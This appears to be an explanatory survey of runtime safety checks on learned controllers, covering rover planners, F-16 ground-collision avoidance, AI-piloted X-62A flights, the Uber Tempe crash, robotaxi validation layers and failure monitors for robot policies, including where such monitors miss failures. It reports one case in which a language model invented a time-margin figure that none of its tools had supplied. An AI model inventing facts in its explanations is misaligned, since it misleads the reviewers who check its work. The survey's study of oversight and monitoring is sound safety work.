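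Researchers have also tried giving language models other roles in route planning. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a conventional search algorithm to plan the route. A language model answers the science team's questions about the result and can rerun the planner with new conditions, but it cannot override the planner. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the planner's data and outputs supported 90.9 percent of the factual claims in the answers. When asked how much time remained within the mission's 24-hour limit, a version using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attributed 1.4 hours of the margin to one segment, a figure that none of its tools had supplied. Reviewers who relied on such explanations would sometimes be checking a route against invented facts, and even an accurate explanation would give them no new observations of the terrain.

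Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026), in *OWLS*, instead use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to assess the ground from the rover's own viewpoint. Given a description of traversable terrain, the model scores every pixel of a single camera image. The program projects those scores onto the ground as permitted speeds and finds the fastest path. The team tested it on a rover on Earth, on 200 simulated terrains for Mars and Moon rovers, and on real planetary images. This approach uses the close-up evidence that Claude lacked, but the same scores determine both where the rover may go and which path the planner chooses. If the model mistakes a rock for flat ground, the planner has no second measurement to reveal the error, though a stereo check after the planner could provide one.

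## Aircraft that cannot stop: automatic ground-collision avoidance and learned pilots

A rover can respond to a veto by standing still, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A check on its pilot therefore needs a fallback action that flies the aircraft out of danger. In a dive, the check has to begin that action while the aircraft is still high enough to avoid hitting the ground.

The US Air Force developed an automatic fallback for the F-16 fighter because pilots were flying working aircraft into the ground. Some had become disoriented, and others had lost consciousness in hard turns. Fabara (2012) counts 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

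### Roll level, then pull up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) runs in the background while the pilot flies. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it uses precise navigation, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict collisions. If it predicts one, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).

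The software has to predict the path of the recovery as well as the dive. A jet pointing at a hillside is still safe if a pull-up started now would clear the hill with margin to spare. The system acts when that margin is about to run out.

Acting so late is deliberate. The FAA VAIL Project describes two main requirements for such systems. The first, "Do No Harm", means the system must not make flying more dangerous, so it switches itself off if it cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors. The second, "Do Not Interfere", means it must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. They can disable the system, and if it often pulled up too early, it would disrupt their work and give them a reason to do so.

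Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot first hears a warning and sees converging chevrons on the head-up display. A conscious pilot can also pull harder than the system does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone. The automatic recovery would therefore have cleared the ground by roughly 380 feet. (EAA (2018) describes the system as locking the pilot's controls during a recovery, which does not fit this case.)

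### The last height at which the switch can act

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which has an untrusted controller that does the normal work, a simpler backup that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Here "untrusted" means only that nobody has proved the controller safe. The switch lets the untrusted controller do anything from which the backup could still recover, and hands control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. In the F-16, the pilot is the untrusted controller and the automatic pull-up is the backup.

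This design is attractive for learned agents because the switch works without a model of how the controller makes decisions. It does need an accurate prediction of what the backup can do.

As an example, suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees with a speed of 250 m per second. It loses 250 × sin 30°, or 125 m of height, every second. Suppose also that it takes 1.5 seconds to respond and roll level before it pulls up at 5 g. The height it needs has two parts:

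height lost before the pull-up = descent rate × reaction time = 125 × 1.5 ≈ 188 m

height lost in the pull-up ≈ speed² × (1 − cos dive angle) / (9.81 × (g-load − 1)) = 250² × 0.134 / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 213 m

The formula subtracts 1 from the g-load because roughly one of the five g only supports the aircraft's weight. It overstates the height lost by about 3 m here. With 50 m of clearance added, the switch must act at about 451 m, or 3.6 seconds before the jet would hit level ground.

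| Dive angle | Descent rate | Lost before pull-up | Lost in pull-up | Switch height with 50 m clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m/s | 65 m | 24 m | 139 m |
| 30° | 125 m/s | 188 m | 213 m | 451 m |
| 60° | 217 m/s | 325 m | 796 m | 1,171 m |

No single minimum altitude would suit all three dives. A limit of 1,171 m would prevent all low flying, while a limit of 139 m would be far too low for the steeper dives.

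A system that only warns the pilot has to act even earlier. If the pilot needs two more seconds to notice the warning and respond, it must sound 250 m higher in the 30-degree dive, at about 700 m. It will then sound during many dives that the pilot has under control. In a 2024 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki note that light aircraft with terrain warning systems still hit the ground too often.

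The backup also has to perform as predicted. If the jet in the example can pull only 4 g, perhaps because it is carrying a heavy load, the pull-up takes about 285 m instead of 213 m. The difference is more than the 50 m of clearance, so the jet hits the ground even though the switch acted at the calculated height. Low speed can have the same effect, because the g-load the wings can produce grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that needs at least 60 m per second to stay level needs about 134 m per second to pull 5 g.

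The switch can wait longer when the aircraft has several possible recoveries. Trombetta (2016) worked on such a design in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*. If the aircraft can no longer climb over a mountain but can still turn to avoid it, the system can wait until the turn is about to become impossible too.

### A stored map instead of a camera

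While the rovers' checks measure the ground during the drive, Auto GCAS, as these sources describe it, measures the aircraft's position and motion and looks up the terrain on a map that the pilot loaded before take-off. It gets the position from GPS and the inertial navigation system, so a fault in that equipment could cause errors in both the pilot's instruments and the collision check.

The map, however, is independent of the pilot's view and judgement. It works at night, in cloud and while the pilot is unconscious. This independence helps a disoriented pilot more than a second camera would, because the pilot is usually wrong about the aircraft's position or attitude rather than the shape of the mountain.

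If the map shows a ridge 80 m lower than it is, the system starts the recovery 80 m too low, which exceeds the 50 m clearance in the example by 30 m. If the map shows the ridge too high, the result is a false pull-up. Position errors have a similar effect on sloping ground. A horizontal error of 100 m on a 30-degree slope changes the expected ground height by 100 × tan 30°, or 58 m.

The "Do No Harm" rule can catch inconsistent sensor data, but not errors in a map that looks plausible. LeClair and colleagues therefore include terrain database management in what certification must cover.

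Perseverance's software keeps the wheels off ground it has not measured, but an aircraft that reaches the edge of its terrain map cannot wait there. The avoidance system could do harm by pulling up without knowing the terrain, but doing nothing leaves the pilot unprotected. The first requirement favours doing nothing, which is reasonable when a competent pilot is flying but much less reasonable when the pilot is an unproven learned agent.

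A terrain map also cannot show other aircraft. Avoiding them requires live information about their movements, just as automated cars need live information about moving obstacles.

For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues call for collision-avoidance functions to be independent of the autopilot. However, the NASA software they tested flew the recovery through a commercial autopilot and autothrottle. In such a design, the decision to intervene can be independent of the autopilot, but a failed autopilot could still prevent the recovery.

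### The record of saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page has no date, so the total may have risen since. The F-35 fighter received the system in 2019.

The U.S. Air Force reports that the laboratory's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure before the F-16 fleet received the system. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. Real emergencies may be less favourable, because a test team can prepare the aircraft and map more carefully than usual.

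The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the deaths in crashes of this type, which account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities. If so, it could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths. The count of saves can't confirm the laboratory's estimate because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, and there appears to be no official public count of those.

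Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their jet, which lacked automatic ground-collision avoidance, flew into the ground. The commander of George's former squadron later said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them, according to the U.S. Air Force.

The evidence also covers false activations. LeClair and colleagues tested a light-aircraft version in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, and it caused few unwanted pull-ups. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) also evaluates NASA's software on "protection" and "nuisance", which correspond to missed hazards and false stops.

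### What stood over the learned pilots

The same arrangement can supervise an AI pilot. The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In December 2022 it flew under the control of learned agents in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The agents operated within test rules. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, mentions "knock-it-off" criteria for ending an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (3,048 m). If that means height above the ground, a jet that broke the limit in the table's 60-degree dive would still have nearly nine seconds before reaching the switch height. That would give a person time to react, which the last-moment switch in Auto GCAS does not.

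Automatic "safety trips" backed up these rules. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed the AI. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the jet and give control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve.

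The safety pilot was the last layer and could also disconnect the agent at any time. According to Calspan, which works on the aircraft, the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer without replacing it, so the pilot can always fly the jet conventionally.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, explain why the trips act before the pilot does. The trips restrict experiments to a small part of the range in which an F-16 can safely fly, so when an agent crosses a limit, the aircraft is still well inside its physical capabilities and a person has room to recover it. They analyze a hypothetical flight in which a neural network flies a jet into formation with another aircraft. Between the network and the trips, they add an automatic layer that corrects the network's commands to avoid collisions and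 keep the jet inside its permitted airspace.

The layers were less useful against a collision with the other aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the dogfighting jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would hardly have had time to notice and correct a wrong turn at that distance, so protection had to come from ending risky approaches earlier.

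Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. The programme made 21 test flights, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Neither statement gives the number of automatic trips, and no such count appears to be public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents stayed well inside the limits or whether the trips often stopped them from exceeding those limits.

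DARPA (2023) reported differences between the simulations and the first real flights, but no major problems. Any backup that uses a simulated model of the aircraft to decide when to take over risks the same mismatch.

### A pilot who attacked the limits

In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested Guardrails, their automatic check against unsafe commands, on the X-62A. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the altitude, airspace and g-load limits that the software was meant to enforce (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

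Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the turn reaches a safe end. Instead of switching abruptly, it then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how early the backup takes effect. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5 percent of the control at a margin of 300 feet, 37 percent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. Auto GCAS waits and then takes over, whereas this method shifts control gradually and leaves the pilot some of it near the limit.

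In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. In another, the software banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it from crossing an airspace boundary while the pilot tried to roll back towards the boundary. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the researchers' 4 g limit. At 200 m per second, such a turn has a radius of about 1.1 km. A jet flying straight at the boundary must therefore start turning at least that far away, and a lower g limit would increase that distance.

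Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. Fourteen independent successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, but each one is stronger evidence than an ordinary safe flight because the pilot was trying to cause a failure.

The tests also exposed weaknesses in the model of the aircraft. The software kept its g-load commands within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. Near the altitude floor, the jet bobbed gently as control shifted back and forth, and the software began to intervene earlier than necessary.

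The researchers also mention that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control speed, and its model did not include changes in speed. An aircraft can therefore stay within its altitude, airspace and g limits while losing the speed it needs for its backup turn. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

A learned agent might find weaknesses that a human attacker would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related safety filter with a neural-network pilot, but only in simulation. After the researchers tuned its settings, the filter kept a detailed model of the X-62A within the aircraft's limits.

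### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Few public accounts describe AI-controlled flights that clearly took place in 2025. By the end of that year, the Test Pilot School was upgrading the X-62A's sensors and computers. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin had tested missile-evasion software on the aircraft, again with pilots on board who could disconnect the software.

In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme that tested improved safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by the user. That official account doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether any agent tried to exceed the limits.

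In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned agent had since flown a more ordinary F-16 under a programme called VENOM, using equipment that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot on board can use a switch to change between human and AI control. In the announcement, DARPA does not mention automatic trips like those on the X-62A or say whether Auto GCAS stays active while the agent is flying.

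DARPA expects this work to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft. These would have no pilot on board to take over after the backup stabilised the aircraft. The backup would have to keep the aircraft flying safely until it landed or a remote operator took over, which is much harder to guarantee than a pull-up lasting a few seconds.

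## Emergency braking in automated cars: obstacles that move

Perseverance can plan with pictures taken two steps earlier because the rocks on Mars stay where they are. Two 1 m steps take about 48 seconds at a steady 4.2 cm per second. A person walking on a street at 1.4 m per second could cover 67 m in that time, so a map made from pictures that old would be useless for avoiding people.

Fresher measurements solve only part of the problem, because a car cannot stop at once. At 20 m per second (45 mph), with very good brakes on dry asphalt, it needs about 2.2 seconds and 22 m to stop. In that time a pedestrian walks 3 m, nearly the width of a traffic lane. Someone safely in the next lane when the car needs to start braking can be in front of it when it arrives. A check on a car therefore has to predict where other people and vehicles will go, and the prediction can be wrong even if every measurement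 is right.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software and sensors, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

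The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None reported a fault. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away.

| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
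| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from where it had been and where objects of that type usually go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 4 m sideways in the first three seconds, so her positions alone would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her.

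Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might want to cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

### A delay to avoid false alarms

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman, based on the recorded speeds. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 m to stop.

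Whenever a hazard required braking beyond Uber's limits, the software delayed braking for one second. In that time it could confirm the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over, although no alarm alerted her. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

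Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. False stops are more dangerous on a road than on Mars. Weast (2020), writing for the chipmaker Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that needless braking will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but they do not always do so. In April 2024, a test car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to a chronology published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Uber's own cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

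Uber had a real problem with false stops, but its fix disabled the brakes just when they were needed most. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits until the last instant, but then it pulls the aircraft up hard.

Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times higher, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. Most of the opportunity to brake had passed in the preceding four seconds, while the software was predicting the wrong path.

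The design relied on the operator to handle whatever the software would not. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier. The NTSB cites research showing that people watch an automated system less carefully the more rarely it fails.

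### Volvo's own emergency braking

The car had left the factory with another check, Volvo's City Safety system, which uses radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Volvo simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This was only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency, but Volvo's system braked without delay. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

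Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, supplied some physical evidence by driving the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

City Safety was off that night because of technical conflicts with Uber's system, not because of false stops. Volvo and Uber said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Turning on Uber's software therefore turned off Volvo's. City Safety had its own sensors, code and test for danger, but it could not brake while Uber's planner, which most needed checking, was driving.

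Uber solved both problems after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances, and left City Safety on. It also changed its own software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and gradually removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in 1.6 seconds from 25 mph and in 2.9 seconds from 45 mph. The software has less to predict when the car can stop sooner, so the result may not hold at the speed of the crash.

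### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to say exactly when a car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems that Intel owned. Their simplest rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. The gap has to be large enough that the rear car can stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect:

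safe gap = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, ρ is its response time, and u is the front car's speed. The rear car's maximum possible acceleration before it responds is a, and b is the minimum braking it can be relied on to apply. B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², and that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

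| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v × ρ | Ground the rear car covers before it responds | 10 m |
| ½ × a × ρ² | Extra ground if it is speeding up at the time | 0.25 m |
| (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) | Its braking distance, from 21 m per second | 55.1 m |
| u² / (2 × B) | Braking distance of the front car, which is subtracted | 25 m |

The safe gap is 40.4 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the gap grows to 45.4 m. If it could stop instantly, the gap would be 65.4 m, the same as for a parked car. With the original braking figures but a response time of 0.8 seconds, the gap is 50 m.

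Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never runs into the one in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that the result holds for travel along a lane. Like the switch in a Simplex system, the rule can check any planner, including a learned one.

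### What the formula takes for granted

The guarantee is only that the car will not cause a crash. If another driver cuts in 15 m ahead of the car in the example, the car has little more than a third of the gap it needs and may be unable to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from swerving into it.

Mobileye's researchers also accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Some cars on the road probably can, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Weast replies that a car prepared for every possibility would have to follow every other car as if it had a racing car's brakes, which would leave very long gaps, slow traffic and annoy other drivers. Mobileye's researchers want regulators to help set the values. This is sensible, because setting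 B means deciding how many missed hazards to accept in exchange for fewer false stops.

The rear car's braking is harder to settle by regulation. In the Intel-funded study *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note that brakes fade when they overheat and that grip varies with ice, water and slope, sometimes in the middle of a stop. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate safe gaps from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each car can brake. In the 20 m/s example, if ice cuts the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car still has grip, the safe gap grows from 40 m to 206 m. As with sand on Mars, the shape of the surface is a poor guide to its grip.

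Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many narrow sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each. The car would then have to work out which set it was in. This would let it keep a shorter gap on a dry road than on an icy hill, but if it mistook ice for wet asphalt, it would keep a gap proven safe only for wet asphalt, which may be too short on ice.

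Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the two cars stop, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a heavy lorry at 20 m/s. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry at only 2 m/s², and the other values are as before. The lorry would take 100 m to stop and the car about 75 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the car closes 17.5 m on the lorry before their speeds match. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. For cases where it doesn't, Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation and use whichever distance is larger.

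All of this assumes that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, lists uncertainty in perception among the factors RSS leaves out. Weast says the rules can help even when a car keeps reclassifying an object, because it can use worst-case values that cover everything the object might be. In Tempe, the software instead assumed that an unknown object would stay still.

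Worst-case assumptions about pedestrians soon become impractical, however. A person can walk nearly 8 m in the 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the crash, so a car that braked for anyone who might step into its path within that time would stop for most people on the pavement. Koopman and colleagues make a similar point about parked cars, any of which could hide a child. They suggest adjusting the assumptions to the evidence, so that the car slows sharply when a ball rolls into the road. But the check then depends again on predicting what people will do, which Uber's software failed to do correctly.

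### Separate checks on robotaxis

The two robotaxi companies that describe such checks in most detail differ in what they separate. Zoox (2026) describes "an extra layer of collision checking" that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a planned path is safe or whether to intervene. The description does not specify whether "its own perception" includes separate sensors or only separate software reading the same ones.

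Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts a validation layer after the learned model that plans its cars' paths. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer is also based on AI, tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software argued against relying on a single model because even the best models still hallucinate.

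Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, generates the car's path and produces signals for validating it. The software on the car mirrors this structure, and Waymo does not mention separate sensors for the validation layer. If the validation layer relies on the model's signals, it can catch a path that runs through a pedestrian the model has detected, but it may have no way of noticing one the model has missed. Perseverance's separate clearance test similarly uses the planner's own height map.

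Zoox's recalls show what such checks must handle. In April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do, which could make a collision unavoidable at speeds above 40 mph. A month later, Zoox recalled its software again because a car pulling away from a stop could lose track of a person lying beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but like a rover's tilt sensor, it responds only after trouble has begun.

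In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Neither account specifies whether the main software or the collision check triggered the hard braking.

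Smoke is hard for any collision check to handle because there may be nothing solid to hit. Radar can pass through it and detect an open road. Waymo gives the similar example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, where its planner relies on a model that interprets camera images to suggest another route. A check that tests only for collisions would let the car drive past the fire, however good its sensors were.

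Stopping is also a less satisfactory fallback for a car than for a rover, because a car that stops to avoid a collision may block a fire engine. A week before the smoke recall, the top US car-safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Neither company publishes how often its check intervenes, how many of those interventions are false stops or how many hazards it misses. Zoox estimates its overall rate of collisions, injuries and deaths before each release, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that the company does not disclose the figure.

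### Whether separate sensors fail separately

Weast makes the strongest numerical case for separate sensors. He proposes two complete systems, one that can drive with cameras alone and one that can drive with radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, ten times better than his target of once in 10 million hours. He says 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure for each system in a few months, but demonstrating the target directly would take an impossible amount of driving.

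Weast assumes this independence but offers no measurements of it. If just 1 percent of one system's failures also affect the other, the two fail together about once in a million hours, and the design misses its target by a factor of ten. To meet the target, the systems can share no more than about 1 failure in 1,100. Different sensors make shared failures less likely, since mud on a camera lens does not block a radar. But the same engineers may train both systems on the same streets, with the same assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

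Measuring such a small overlap on the road would eliminate the saving. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 failure in 1,100 is shared, engineers would need to observe about 3,300 failures of one system without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 33 million hours of driving, while demonstrating the 10-million-hour target directly would take about 30 million hours without a joint failure.

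Staged tests could find shared failures much sooner, because engineers can choose smoke, glare or odd-looking pedestrians that are likely to make both systems fail. The tests would show which conditions cause shared failures, but not how often those conditions occur in traffic. Zoox already stages hard-to-perceive scenes on closed courses, but it has not published how its main software and its collision check performed on the same scenes.

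## Monitors for learned robot policies: separate sensing or the policy's own signals

Researchers can compare monitors more easily on robot arms than on cars. A dropped block harms nobody, so they can record hundreds of failures and run several monitors on the same recordings. Many of these arms use vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These arms often fail by missing a grasp, freezing or spilling something, which a collision test would not catch. A monitor can check for such failures using the policy's internal features, the camera images or data from a sensor that the policy lacks.

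### Reading the policy's internal features

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the last layer of a VLA's internal features, the numbers the model uses to compute its next movement. The VLA has already computed these features, so the monitor adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

The monitor updates a failure score as the robot works and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Gu and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction. They ran the monitor on successful attempts and chose a threshold that a given share of those attempts, such as 85 percent, never crossed. With an 85 percent share, at most about 15 percent of new successful attempts will cause a false alarm, provided they resemble the old ones.

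On a real Franka research arm, the team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and left three tasks out of training. On familiar tasks, the AUROC (the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success) was 0.87. On the unseen tasks it fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In three of five test set-ups, the monitor also raised false alarms on more successful attempts at unseen tasks than the threshold was meant to allow, interrupting those attempts.

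In simulation with one VLA, the monitor predicted 40 percent of failures by the end of the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the monitor was probably reacting to the task or the starting scene. An operator could use such an alarm to decide not to begin, but not to identify which movement to correct.

### Giving the same images to another model

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's camera images to a separate vision model, DINOv2, and trains a detector on its output to recognise failure. A second network takes the policy's proposed movement and predicts the score the detector would give the result. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses a threshold based on successful attempts, so the alarm can come before the arm moves.

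The team tested it on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes under the control of π0.5, a widely used VLA. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 71, 90 and 80 percent on the three tasks. A SAFE monitor scored 69, 89 and 68 percent on the same recordings.

Liu and colleagues also report a score that penalises late alarms, which was 0.818 for the plates. Comparing it with the balanced accuracy of 0.900 gives the average time of a correct alarm:

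share of the attempt elapsed = 2 × (0.900 − 0.818) / share of failures caught

A balanced accuracy of 90 percent means the monitor caught at least 80 percent of failures. Its correct alarms came on average 16 to 21 percent of the way through an attempt. The team recorded the alarms without acting on them. They also trained the monitor on each task it watched, so these tests do not cover unfamiliar tasks.

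In simulation with four policies, SAFE's balanced accuracy ranged from 56 to 87 percent, and ReAP's from 77 to 87 percent. One likely reason is that SAFE uses the policy's own features, which for some policies separate success from failure poorly, while ReAP uses DINOv2's features, which do not depend on the policy.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, reached a result more favourable to internal features. They fitted a linear formula that estimates from π0.5's features how much of the task remains, using only successful demonstrations. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual pace:

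score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / usual duration)

If the formula estimates that 80 percent of the task remains when half the usual time has passed, the score is 0.3. The team compared this probe with SAFE and with Robometer, a model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. They used 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, and allowed each monitor false alarms on 5 percent of the successful attempts.

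| Monitor | Input | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
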